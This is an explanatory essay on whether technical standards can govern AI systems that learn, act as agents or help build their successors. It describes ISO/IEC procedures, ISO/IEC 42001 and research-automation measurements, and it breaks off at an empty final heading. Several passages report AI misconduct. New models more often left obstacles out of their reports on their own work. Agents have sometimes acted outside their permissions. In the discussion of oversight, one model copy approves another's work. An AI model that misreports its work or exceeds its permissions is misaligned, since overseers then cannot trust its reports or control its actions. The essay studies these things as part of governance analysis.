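# Can technical standards govern AI systems that change themselves?

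## What is a technical standard, and how does a voluntary document come to bind anyone?

A technical standard is a published document of rules or characteristics for a product, process or organisation that the interested parties have agreed on. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and the tests for children's car seats. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have worked together on standards for artificial intelligence since 2017. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) points out that this was before most countries had an official AI strategy. A legislature can require AI systems to be accurate and robust, but somebody has to decide what "robust" means for a given system and how to measure it. Legislators increasingly leave that to standards bodies, the organisations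 that run the process of agreement.

Most standards concern products that do not change after testing. Some AI systems' behaviour does change after their assessment, because they learn in use, act on their own or help to build their successors. The term *self-adapting system* covers all of these. Whether standards can govern such systems depends partly on the systems and partly on what a standard is and why anyone follows one.

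Under the usual definition, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides, for common and repeated use, "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results", and its aim is "the optimum degree of order in a given context". The definition comes from a vocabulary that ISO and the IEC published in 2004 and confirmed on review in February 2026, and Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces it under *standard*. A note adds that standards should be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", but nothing in the definition makes them compulsory.

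Some scholars use "standard" more broadly, for any influential rule set by an expert body. Roberts and Ziosi keep to the narrow sense in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* because the broad one covers too many different documents to analyse together. The narrow sense is also the useful one here, since much of the legal force of standards depends on the "recognized body" that approves them.

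### Who writes them

The members of ISO and the IEC are countries. Each has one vote and is represented by one national body, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Their joint AI committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Roberts and Ziosi count 45 countries that participate in it and 25 that observe. The national bodies nominate experts to draft the text, and ISO treats those experts as independent, not as delegates of their country. Many work in industry. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and some described large technology companies placing experts on several national committees at once, which gives one company some influence over several countries' votes.

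CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, and usually act together. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a broader membership and writes AI standards that sometimes complement and sometimes compete with those of ISO and the IEC. The International Telecommunication Union deals mainly with AI in networks.

Other groups publish documents that serve much the same purpose without going through the formal procedure. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, issues benchmarks for AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, issues technical reports, and government AI safety and security institutes issue guidance and tests. These groups move faster than the formal bodies and work more closely with the leading developers. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal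 committees.

Much of this output is better described as *technical specifications*. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards, which give guidance on rules and processes, from specifications, which prescribe detailed technical requirements. A standard is enough for a shipping container, because manufacturers can build to its dimensions and performance requirements and testers can check against them. They think a standard is not enough for an advanced AI model. It might require an evaluation before release, and a specification would then supply the benchmark and the method for running it.

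ISO and the IEC also use "Technical Specification" as the name for a type of document they publish, which a committee can issue while a subject is still under development. The Publicly Available Specification is a lighter document for urgent market needs. A simple majority can approve one, and it lapses after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

### From proposal to review

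The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for both organisations, sets out the steps for developing an international standard. "Participating members" below are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in the committee.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and in a large committee at least five countries ready to supply experts |
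| Preparation | A working group writes a working draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts, for 8 to 16 weeks each | Consensus among participating members |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft for six weeks, with no further technical changes | The same thresholds as at enquiry |
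| Publication | The central office publishes the text within six weeks | None |
| Review | The committee confirms, revises, amends or withdraws the standard | Within five years for a first edition, then up to 12 years after each confirmation |

In this procedure, consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the standard, after an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto, and the committee's leadership alone judges whether consensus exists.

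ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its development or use of AI. Like any standard, it had to begin with a proposal, in which the proposers argue that existing documents leave a gap. ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* on the risks of generative AI, for instance, stated that no standard defined the responsibilities of the various parties, and reviewed the existing ones to show where they fell short. After its own proposal, 42001 went through working drafts and committee drafts.

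By the end of 2022 the text had reached the enquiry stage. BSI would close its public comment period very early in 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. The law firm CMS, in *Managing AI*, expected publication in August 2023. But the final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December, according to the cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). ISO published the 51-page standard that December and priced it at 225 Swiss francs.

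Other standards bodies then took up the text without rewriting it. In July 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards issued it as an identical Indian Standard. CEN-CENELEC put it to a European enquiry in November 2025, and in May 2026 the Slovenian standards body, SIST, published the European version as a national standard. ISO's glossary describes European standards, which carry the letters EN, as mandatory for the members of CEN. This means that national standards bodies must adopt the text, but a Slovenian company remains free to ignore it. 42001 itself is due for review by the end of 2028, under the current five-year maximum for a first edition.

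Its introduction says that AI systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use, so using them responsibly needs special consideration. It also leaves each organisation to choose its own risk-management and life-cycle processes.

### Kinds of standard

Standards differ in what they fix, and for self-adapting systems the differences matter a good deal.

A vocabulary standard defines terms. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 incorporates its definitions, so that an auditor in India and a developer in Slovenia can mean the same thing by the same words.

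A measurement or test-method standard specifies how to measure or test something. ISO/IEC 4213, for example, covers assessing how well a machine-learning system sorts items into classes. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2021) listed it as forthcoming. Two laboratories that use the same method can compare results, but they can't determine from the method alone whether a result is good enough.

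A product-performance standard sets what a product must achieve. The American federal standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature for washing the test dummy's clothes. AI has few standards of this kind. The nearest examples in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) are ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 on robustness testing and ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias, and Schiff notes that such documents often lack numerical thresholds. Both are Technical Reports (TR), which cannot contain requirements under ISO and IEC rules.

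A management-system standard applies to the organisation. Under 42001, a company writes policies, assesses risks, audits itself, has its management review the results and corrects problems, in a repeating cycle. ISO contrasts this with examining the details of specific AI applications. A company can therefore conform while its products change, and conformity does not directly measure how any one product behaves.

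Interoperability standards let separate systems work together. ISO/IEC 19941 does this for cloud services, and the International Telecommunication Union's Y.3176 helps operators integrate AI into their networks.

Schiff draws a distinction between process and outcome standards that cuts across these kinds. A process standard prescribes steps, such as an impact assessment or a record of where training data came from. An auditor can check these steps fairly easily, but a firm can also go through them mechanically. An outcome standard prescribes a result and lets the firm choose how to reach it, which allows for invention but is harder to audit and easier to game.

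### Why some standards need a push

Firms adopt interoperability standards without much persuasion because they bear the loss if they don't. A railway wagon of the wrong gauge, for example, cannot use the track. But when a standard protects other people, a firm may pay to comply while those people get the benefit.

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal built this difference into a classification of the problems that standards solve, which Roberts and Ziosi apply to AI:

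- *Technological interconnectivity* is the rail-gauge problem. Advanced AI has produced little demand for such standards, because one company's model seldom has to fit together with another's.
- *Transactional interconnectivity* concerns dealings between organisations. Standard contracts make these cheaper, and the main AI examples are licences that set the terms for sharing models and data sets.
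- *Physical externalities* are effects of one party's conduct on another, with pollution as the textbook case. AI safety standards belong here.
- *Policy externalities* arise when one jurisdiction's laws affect people elsewhere, as when companies follow EU rules outside the EU. Common standards can reduce the friction.

Most AI standards work addresses the two kinds of externality, where self-interest gives the least reason to adopt a standard. Roberts and Ziosi use this to explain why the history of the internet is a poor guide. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and nimbler organisation, displaced ISO there, but it was writing interconnectivity standards that its participants needed for their own products to work. AI developers have no comparable reason to agree on strict safety rules. Interviewees also reported that few organisations adopt international AI standards, with 42001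 as a partial exception. Adoption of an AI safety standard therefore depends heavily on outside pressure.

### How a voluntary text gains force

Citation in law is the most direct source of pressure. A legislature or regulator can make a standard compulsory by referring to it. The American workplace-safety regulator, for instance, often refers to ANSI standards and updates its references when new versions appear. Lawmakers can also treat compliance with a standard as sufficient but not necessary, so that a firm may satisfy the law in another way if it can show that it has. ISO and the IEC expect such uses, and on the cover of the final draft of 42001 they asked reviewers to bear in mind that national regulations might one day refer to the text.

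The EU has a formal system for standards that are sufficient but not necessary for complying with a law. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard in support of the law. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's *Official Journal*, it is a *harmonised standard*, and following it creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption is limited to those requirements, and an EN number without the citation does not create it. A manufacturer can decline to use the standard, but must then demonstrate by its own means that it complies. This is expensive and uncertain enough that manufacturers normally follow the standard, even though it is formally voluntary. The EU's AI Act relies on this mechanism.

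Contracts can also make a standard binding, without a statute. A government or a large company can buy only from suppliers who follow the standard. Roberts and Ziosi cite the "New Walmart Effect", in which a dominant buyer changes the behaviour of its whole supply chain by demanding certification. They doubt that it will work as well for AI, because customers in every sector use the same few general-purpose models and hardly any single buyer is large enough to set terms for the developers. An insurer could in principle also require certification as a condition of cover, or offer a lower premium in return for it.

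Buyers and insurers can seldom inspect an AI developer themselves, so they want a certificate. Certification is one form of *conformity assessment*, the check that a product or organisation meets its requirements. An outside body examines the organisation against the standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. SC 42 has written competence requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to 42001. According to the proposal for that work, which BSI put out for comment, comparable certificates would let countries recognise one another's, which would ease access to foreign markets.

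Courts can give legal weight to a standard even when no legislature has done so. A published standard is an obvious reference point for a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and compliance can help protect the company from liability. The protection is incomplete. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws a comparison with medicine, where courts hear expert witnesses on what a reasonable doctor would have done, and following the written standard does not necessarily excuse harm.

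Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Article 2.4 allows exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and these exceptions are broad enough that national rules still differ.

Nearly all these routes depend on a sale, a licence to sell or a lawsuit after harm. Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that this is a weakness, because market forces will not lead developers to adopt standards for fundamental research and other work far removed from any transaction. This matters for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it, because such research can go on inside a company for a long time before there is a product to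 buy or certify.

### Two positions

Sceptics argue that no written rule can keep up with a self-adapting system, and that slow committees are only part of the reason. Schiff and many others describe a pacing problem, in which AI develops faster than committees can reach consensus and revise their standards. The deeper objection would hold even if committees worked quickly. Certifying a product extends the result of one examination to its later use. This is sound for a container, which stays the same, but when a system learns, acts on its own or contributes to its successor, the system in use is no longer the one that was examined. Roberts and Ziosi note that some relevant properties of AI may appear only after deployment, and their interviewees feared that a certificate for a constantly changing model could lose its value shortly after issue. More detailed requirements would not help, because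 they would still describe the system as it was before it changed. Standards for organisations avoid this problem but leave the system itself unexamined, so a company can have every procedure in order while nobody knows what its AI will do next. If the sceptics are right, relying on standards is worse than useless, because the law then gives official weight to assurances about a system that no longer exists.

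The opposing position is that standards remain the main practical tool because the other tools depend on them. A regulator who requires adequate testing, an auditor who checks it and two governments that agree to limit a dangerous capability all need a common text on what to measure and what counts as a pass. If standards bodies did not write it, someone else would have to write much the same document. Cihon adds that the necessary institutions already exist. International standards bodies have spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and treaties, national mandates and procurement rules can enforce the standards they agree on. Rivals who distrust each other can start with shared definitions and measurements and agree on limits later, as governments did on nuclear testing and the ozone layer. Standards can also apply to systems that keep changing. They can require a developer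 to monitor a system, test it again after specified changes and name a person with the authority to stop it, while faster bodies keep the detailed test specifications up to date. These duties matter more the more a system changes, and without an agreed text each developer would decide for itself what they are and whether it has met them.

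## In what ways do AI systems change themselves today?

Whether a test result still applies to an AI system depends on what has changed since the test. The maker may have replaced the model, or the model may have kept learning. An agent built on the model may have written itself new notes and programs. The model may also have helped build a successor, which is a different system. What stays in place for a standard to refer to differs in each case.

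| Kind of change | What changes | What a standard could still treat as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Updates by the maker | The model, at a known moment | The product, until the next version |
| Learning from data in use | The numbers inside the model, little by little | The change procedure |
| An agent's memory, tools and code | Everything around the model | The model and the limits on the agent, but not the agent's behaviour |
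| AI doing part of the research | The next model, and how soon it arrives | The developer and its procedures |
| Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement | The next model and the process that produces it | Perhaps nothing except the computers and their owner |

### Updates by the maker

Most AI models stay as they are until their makers replace them. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and these don't change while people use the model. Meanwhile, the maker trains another version, tests it and moves users to it.

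On 17 November 2026, the American developer OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for difficult projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results from less output text. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported more mixed results from safety tests. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Both new models also more often left obstacles they had met out of their reports on their work, so a customer who had found the old model's reports complete would have to check again. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on risky security requests, which made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

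This is still the easiest kind of change for a standards body to handle, because each version has a name, a date and fixed weights, so two laboratories can test the same object. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, includes a change log. But filters and instructions around a model can alter its behaviour while the weights stay the same, so a certificate would have to identify those too. When a new version arrives, the certificate lapses, but the same procedure can still specify which tests to repeat and how much worse a result may get before the maker has to act.

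### Learning from data in use

A bank's fraud detector can learn while it works. It scores a payment, the bank later finds out whether the payment was fraudulent, and a learning algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The simplest rule for doing this is:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

A fraud detector that learns from each payment adjusts its weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which its error would grow fastest. After a million payments, it may treat a given customer quite differently, even though nobody has issued an update.

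Unlike a fixed model, such a system can keep up with new kinds of fraud. But it learns from data that nobody has vetted, and its own decisions shape that data. If the bank blocks a payment, for example, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate. The system can also get worse at rare cases while it improves on common ones.

At the end of 2026, this kind of learning is found mostly in narrower systems. Kriuk (2026) points out in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that the large models behind chatbots adapt to new tasks mainly through prompts, document retrieval and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but in a training session that somebody sets up and ends. Kriuk adds that the structure of these models does not adapt at all, so a large language model does not turn into a simple decision tree when a problem suits one.

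When a model learns continually, a test report on its weights soon goes out of date, but the rule that updates them can stay the same. A standard could specify that rule, the step size, the data the model may learn from and the tests that new weights must pass before they take effect. It could also require the operator to keep an earlier copy of the weights and restore it if performance falls below a set level.

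### Agents with fixed weights

An *agent* is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model receives a text containing the task, instructions and the results so far, and proposes an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the text as well as the weights, and the agent can write much of that text itself.

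An AI agent may save notes that it reads in later sessions, so a mistake in March can affect its work in June. It may connect to a new tool, such as a company's payment system. It may also write a program, store it and reuse it, which gives the agent an ability it lacked during testing. Two firms that install the same model on the same day can therefore end up with agents that behave quite differently, even if the model's maker does nothing.

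These agents are widely used. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a progression from chatbots that wrote code for people to copy by hand to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. OpenAI's counts of agents running at once include subagents that other agents started.

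Testing the model with an empty memory covers only the agent's starting condition. A standard could still treat the model's weights as fixed, and also the limits on which tools the agent may use and what it may store, although agents have sometimes acted outside their permissions. The standard would also have to specify who is responsible, because the customer who assembles the agent is often not the company that trained the model.

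### AI doing part of the research

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and keeping training runs going, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems now do much of the engineering and some of the research. Even if the model doing this work stays the same, its work goes into the next model, which may then do a larger share of the work on the one after that.

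Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in July that the figure still implies that researchers' effective output more than doubled, if the code is as good as before. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard one in economics, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding would get about 2.8 times as much done (the square root of eight), because the other half of the job has not sped up.

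Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making a small AI training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

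Anthropic tested Claude models' judgement by asking them for a better next step at 129 moments, chosen because a researcher had followed an unproductive direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the human's move had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

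Claude agents have also run a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

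Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to measure this progress with a single figure. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, a level it labels AL4. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". An AI classifier judged how often agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.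 High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured themselves, and their results are not comparable because Anthropic's 26% is a share of work and OpenAI's "intern" is a level of ability. OpenAI has since classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement under its own risk framework. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as calling Astra the first model at that level to be released externally. GPT-6.2 Sol fell below the threshold.

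The first substantial outside check came on 5 November, when METR reported on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, staff put their productivity with the newest model at up to 12 times what it would otherwise be, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

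The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up.

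Even a true doubling would not show that the process can sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what that would take. Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability. A higher *A* affects the pace of further improvement, *Ȧ*, directly, because past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier. It also raises AI capabilities, *C*, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. The authors measure each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another, and add the two effects:

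total effect = ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*)

With staff and computing power held constant, growth speeds up by itself only if the total exceeds one. At exactly one, growth stays exponential at a steady rate. Below one, improvements still arrive but the growth rate falls. The direct effect is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors because ideas become harder to find, so AI's contribution would have to make up the difference.

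Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers on this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. To sustain an acceleration, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of around 9% since the launch of coding agents. Compounded over ten points, 9% multiplies productivity by about 2.4 and 15% by about 4. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. The 9% figure has the same weaknesses as the reports it is based on. It also predates METR's assessment, but the two findings are compatible because METR measured progress at a company whose resources were still growing, while Cunningham and colleagues modeled what would happen if resources stopped growing.

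A shortage of human judgement, computing power for experiments or good data could later weaken the self-improvement loop. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

For this kind of change, a standard would work better if it applied to the developer rather than the product, because the successor does not exist while its predecessor is helping to build it. The standard could specify who approves experiments, who reviews code and how the company measures AI's contribution. OpenAI has proposed international standards for some of this. A standard that required review without specifying the reviewer would allow one copy of a model to approve another's work. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

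### Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement

In fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, AI systems would even choose the experiments and judge the results. The term "recursive self-improvement" on its own is less precise. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, some only to full automation, and others to feedback that speeds progress. OpenAI has used both a strict sense and a looser one under which recursive self-improvement has already begun. On 9 September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that present research acceleration "is not recursive self-improvement". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that a company proposal of 21 September used the term more loosely, for AI systems that take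 on more of the work of developing their successors.

Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", and OpenAI's later proposal repeated this. Anthropic had said much the same in June. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay published by OpenAI that he strongly expected the current speed of progress to be sustainable into recursive self-improvement, and he called for "extreme caution".

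The evidence since then points to faster progress with people still in charge. METR found in November that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its view that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He was describing partial automation, in which researchers and models work together.

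Anthropic has also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already met it. The definition concerns the speed of progress, so a company could meet it while people still made every important decision. The same newsletter argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that AI's judgement will improve as its coding did, and Anthropic's tests of judgement give only early support for that.

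Full automation would not necessarily lead to the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. Cunningham and colleagues use that term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and in their model, diminishing returns or a shortage of some input could prevent this.

If AI development became fully autonomous, a standard would have little to refer to, because any product it described would soon be replaced and AI systems would be rewriting the procedure for change. The developer would still exist, but its staff might not understand the decisions made in its name. Anthropic expects that the supply of computing power would then largely determine the pace of development, and that people would move into oversight and verification. A government could still regulate computers and their owners, but a standard for how people conduct AI research would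 have to take effect before AI systems took over that work.

### Self-governing, self-adapting and self-improving

Much of the debate treats these three properties as one. *What Is the AI Singularity?*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes AI that improves itself without human intervention and, in the same passage, AI that makes decisions "beyond human comprehension". Its list of relevant standards starts with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI.

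A self-governing system chooses its actions without a person's approval at each step. An agent with fixed weights and no lasting memory can work this way for hours, but it does not adapt from one job to the next. A self-adapting system changes after its assessment, but it may have no freedom to act. A bank's fraud detector, for example, changes with every batch of payments but only scores them. If criminals feed it misleading payments, it adapts to them and becomes worse at detecting fraud.

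Self-improvement means that the changes make a system, or its successor, more capable. People can keep control of this process, as in Anthropic's speedup exercise, where Claude made an AI training program many times faster but people had set the goal and the correctness checks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion. In the weak form, a technology is a key input to its own production, and AI developers have long used AI this way. The author wants laws against a narrower danger, AI that controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

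The distinction affects what a rule would cover. A ban on self-improvement in the loose sense would cover a researcher who asks a model to find a bug in training code, but not an autonomous agent with fixed weights that moves money between accounts, because that agent does not improve any AI system.

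## Can standards be written as fast as AI changes?

Until October 2026, an ISO committee could plan to write a standard in 18, 24 or 36 months. On ISO's planning chart, this period began when the members approved the proposal. In the 24-month and 36-month plans, drafting stopped about a year before publication to leave time for translation, the vote by all national bodies, work on their comments and final processing. ISO/IEC 42001 also took about a year to go from the enquiry stage to publication. In an older ISO planner, two years was "accelerated" and three years was the default, though committees could shorten every stage.

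ISO and the IEC have since dropped the separate tracks. ISO (2026) told its committees that, under rules in force since 5 October, every project must reach approval within 36 months. An international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, and a project that still misses its deadline lapses automatically. Before the 36 months begin, a committee may spend up to 24 months on a preliminary idea, and the vote on a formal proposal normally takes 12 weeks, though JISC/JSA (2026), the Japanese standards organisations, quote a rule that lets the chair cut it to eight. A slow project could therefore take more than six years from first idea to approval (24 + 3 + 36 + 12 = 75 months), though a quick one can take much less.

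### Drafting time and doubling time

METR expresses AI progress as a length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. That length doubles roughly every four months, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. METR's longer series, from 2019 to 2025, gives about seven months. The growth that takes place while a committee works is:

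growth = 2^(months of work ÷ months per doubling)

Six four-month doublings fit into 24 months, for example, so the growth is 2^6, or 64-fold.

| Time to write the standard | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 48 months (the new limit with its full extension) | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

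Suppose the best AI systems can handle one-hour tasks when a committee begins writing a standard. If the length of the tasks they can handle doubles every four months, they will handle 23-hour tasks after 18 months and 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time human work, after 36 months.

This assumes that the trend holds, which nobody can confirm at such lengths because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Standards also rarely regulate task length, and growth in ability makes only some of their clauses obsolete. A requirement to record every model version applies equally well whether a system works for an hour or for three months. But a requirement that a person check the result of each task loses much of its value when a task lasts three months, since the system may have taken thousands of steps before anyone looks.

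Trout and colleagues see a similar problem for insurers, whose pricing models rely on past claims and so lag behind the agents being insured. They recommend that insurers test an agent's current performance. But tests also go out of date, sometimes faster than the standards that cite them. For example, when the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics test, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026 and cut it from 50 problems to 43.

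If ISO's members had approved work on a standard based on that test in July 2025, the shortest track would have delivered it in January 2027. The test would have stopped distinguishing the best models about four months earlier. The committee would also have had to replace the test's problems halfway through the work.

### Fairness in language models

Growth rates do not explain why a particular standard goes out of date. In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi studied one case, the standards for fairness in large language models. They interviewed 50 people, including people who draft standards at the formal bodies, people at competing consortia, and the officials and companies that use the results. They used interviews because there is very little public data on who proposes or drafts a standard, and none on who adopts it. They included outsiders because committee members have an interest in producing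 more standards. One interviewee said that to some committee members "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". ISO supported the research with a grant. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that fairness is representative of all AI issues. They chose it partly because work on it was fairly mature.

Researchers know a good deal about bias in systems that sort job applicants, because people can count the results. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group may indicate discrimination. If a program accepts 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

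A language model writes text, so often there is no selection rate to calculate. It may stereotype a group without rejecting anyone, and the bias can come from its training data or from the way a user words a question. Many products use the same model, so a fault in it appears in all of them, and its maker updates it often. ISO and the IEC issued TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias, in 2024, well after ChatGPT came into wide use. It describes metrics and methods of correction but does not deal specifically with language models, so its users have to work out how much of it applies. Many existing standards have this problem because their drafters had classification systems in mind. A committee could not have predicted the move to a different kind of output by extending a doubling curve.

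Roberts and Ziosi found four obstacles to standards for such systems.

Uptake of international AI standards is low, partly because consortia and government institutes publish so many documents on the same subjects that interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice.

Standards bodies expect members to settle disagreements on technical grounds, but fairness is partly a moral and legal question. One interviewee said that deploying a system that followed the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. An ISO/IEC report on bias, TR 24027, avoids the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not addressing fairness directly.

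Small companies, civil society groups and countries in the Global South are underrepresented in standards development. One interviewee said large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months, the length of ISO's shortest development track, to feel comfortable in the process.

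The models change often, and experts have not agreed on how to measure fairness in free text. ISO needs consensus to pass a standard, so a committee has to wait for the research as well as the votes.

Widening participation in standards work can slow it down. Some interviewees said this had happened because people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. A smaller group of full-time experts would finish sooner, but many of those experts work for the companies that the standard is supposed to restrain.

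### Shortcuts and what they cost

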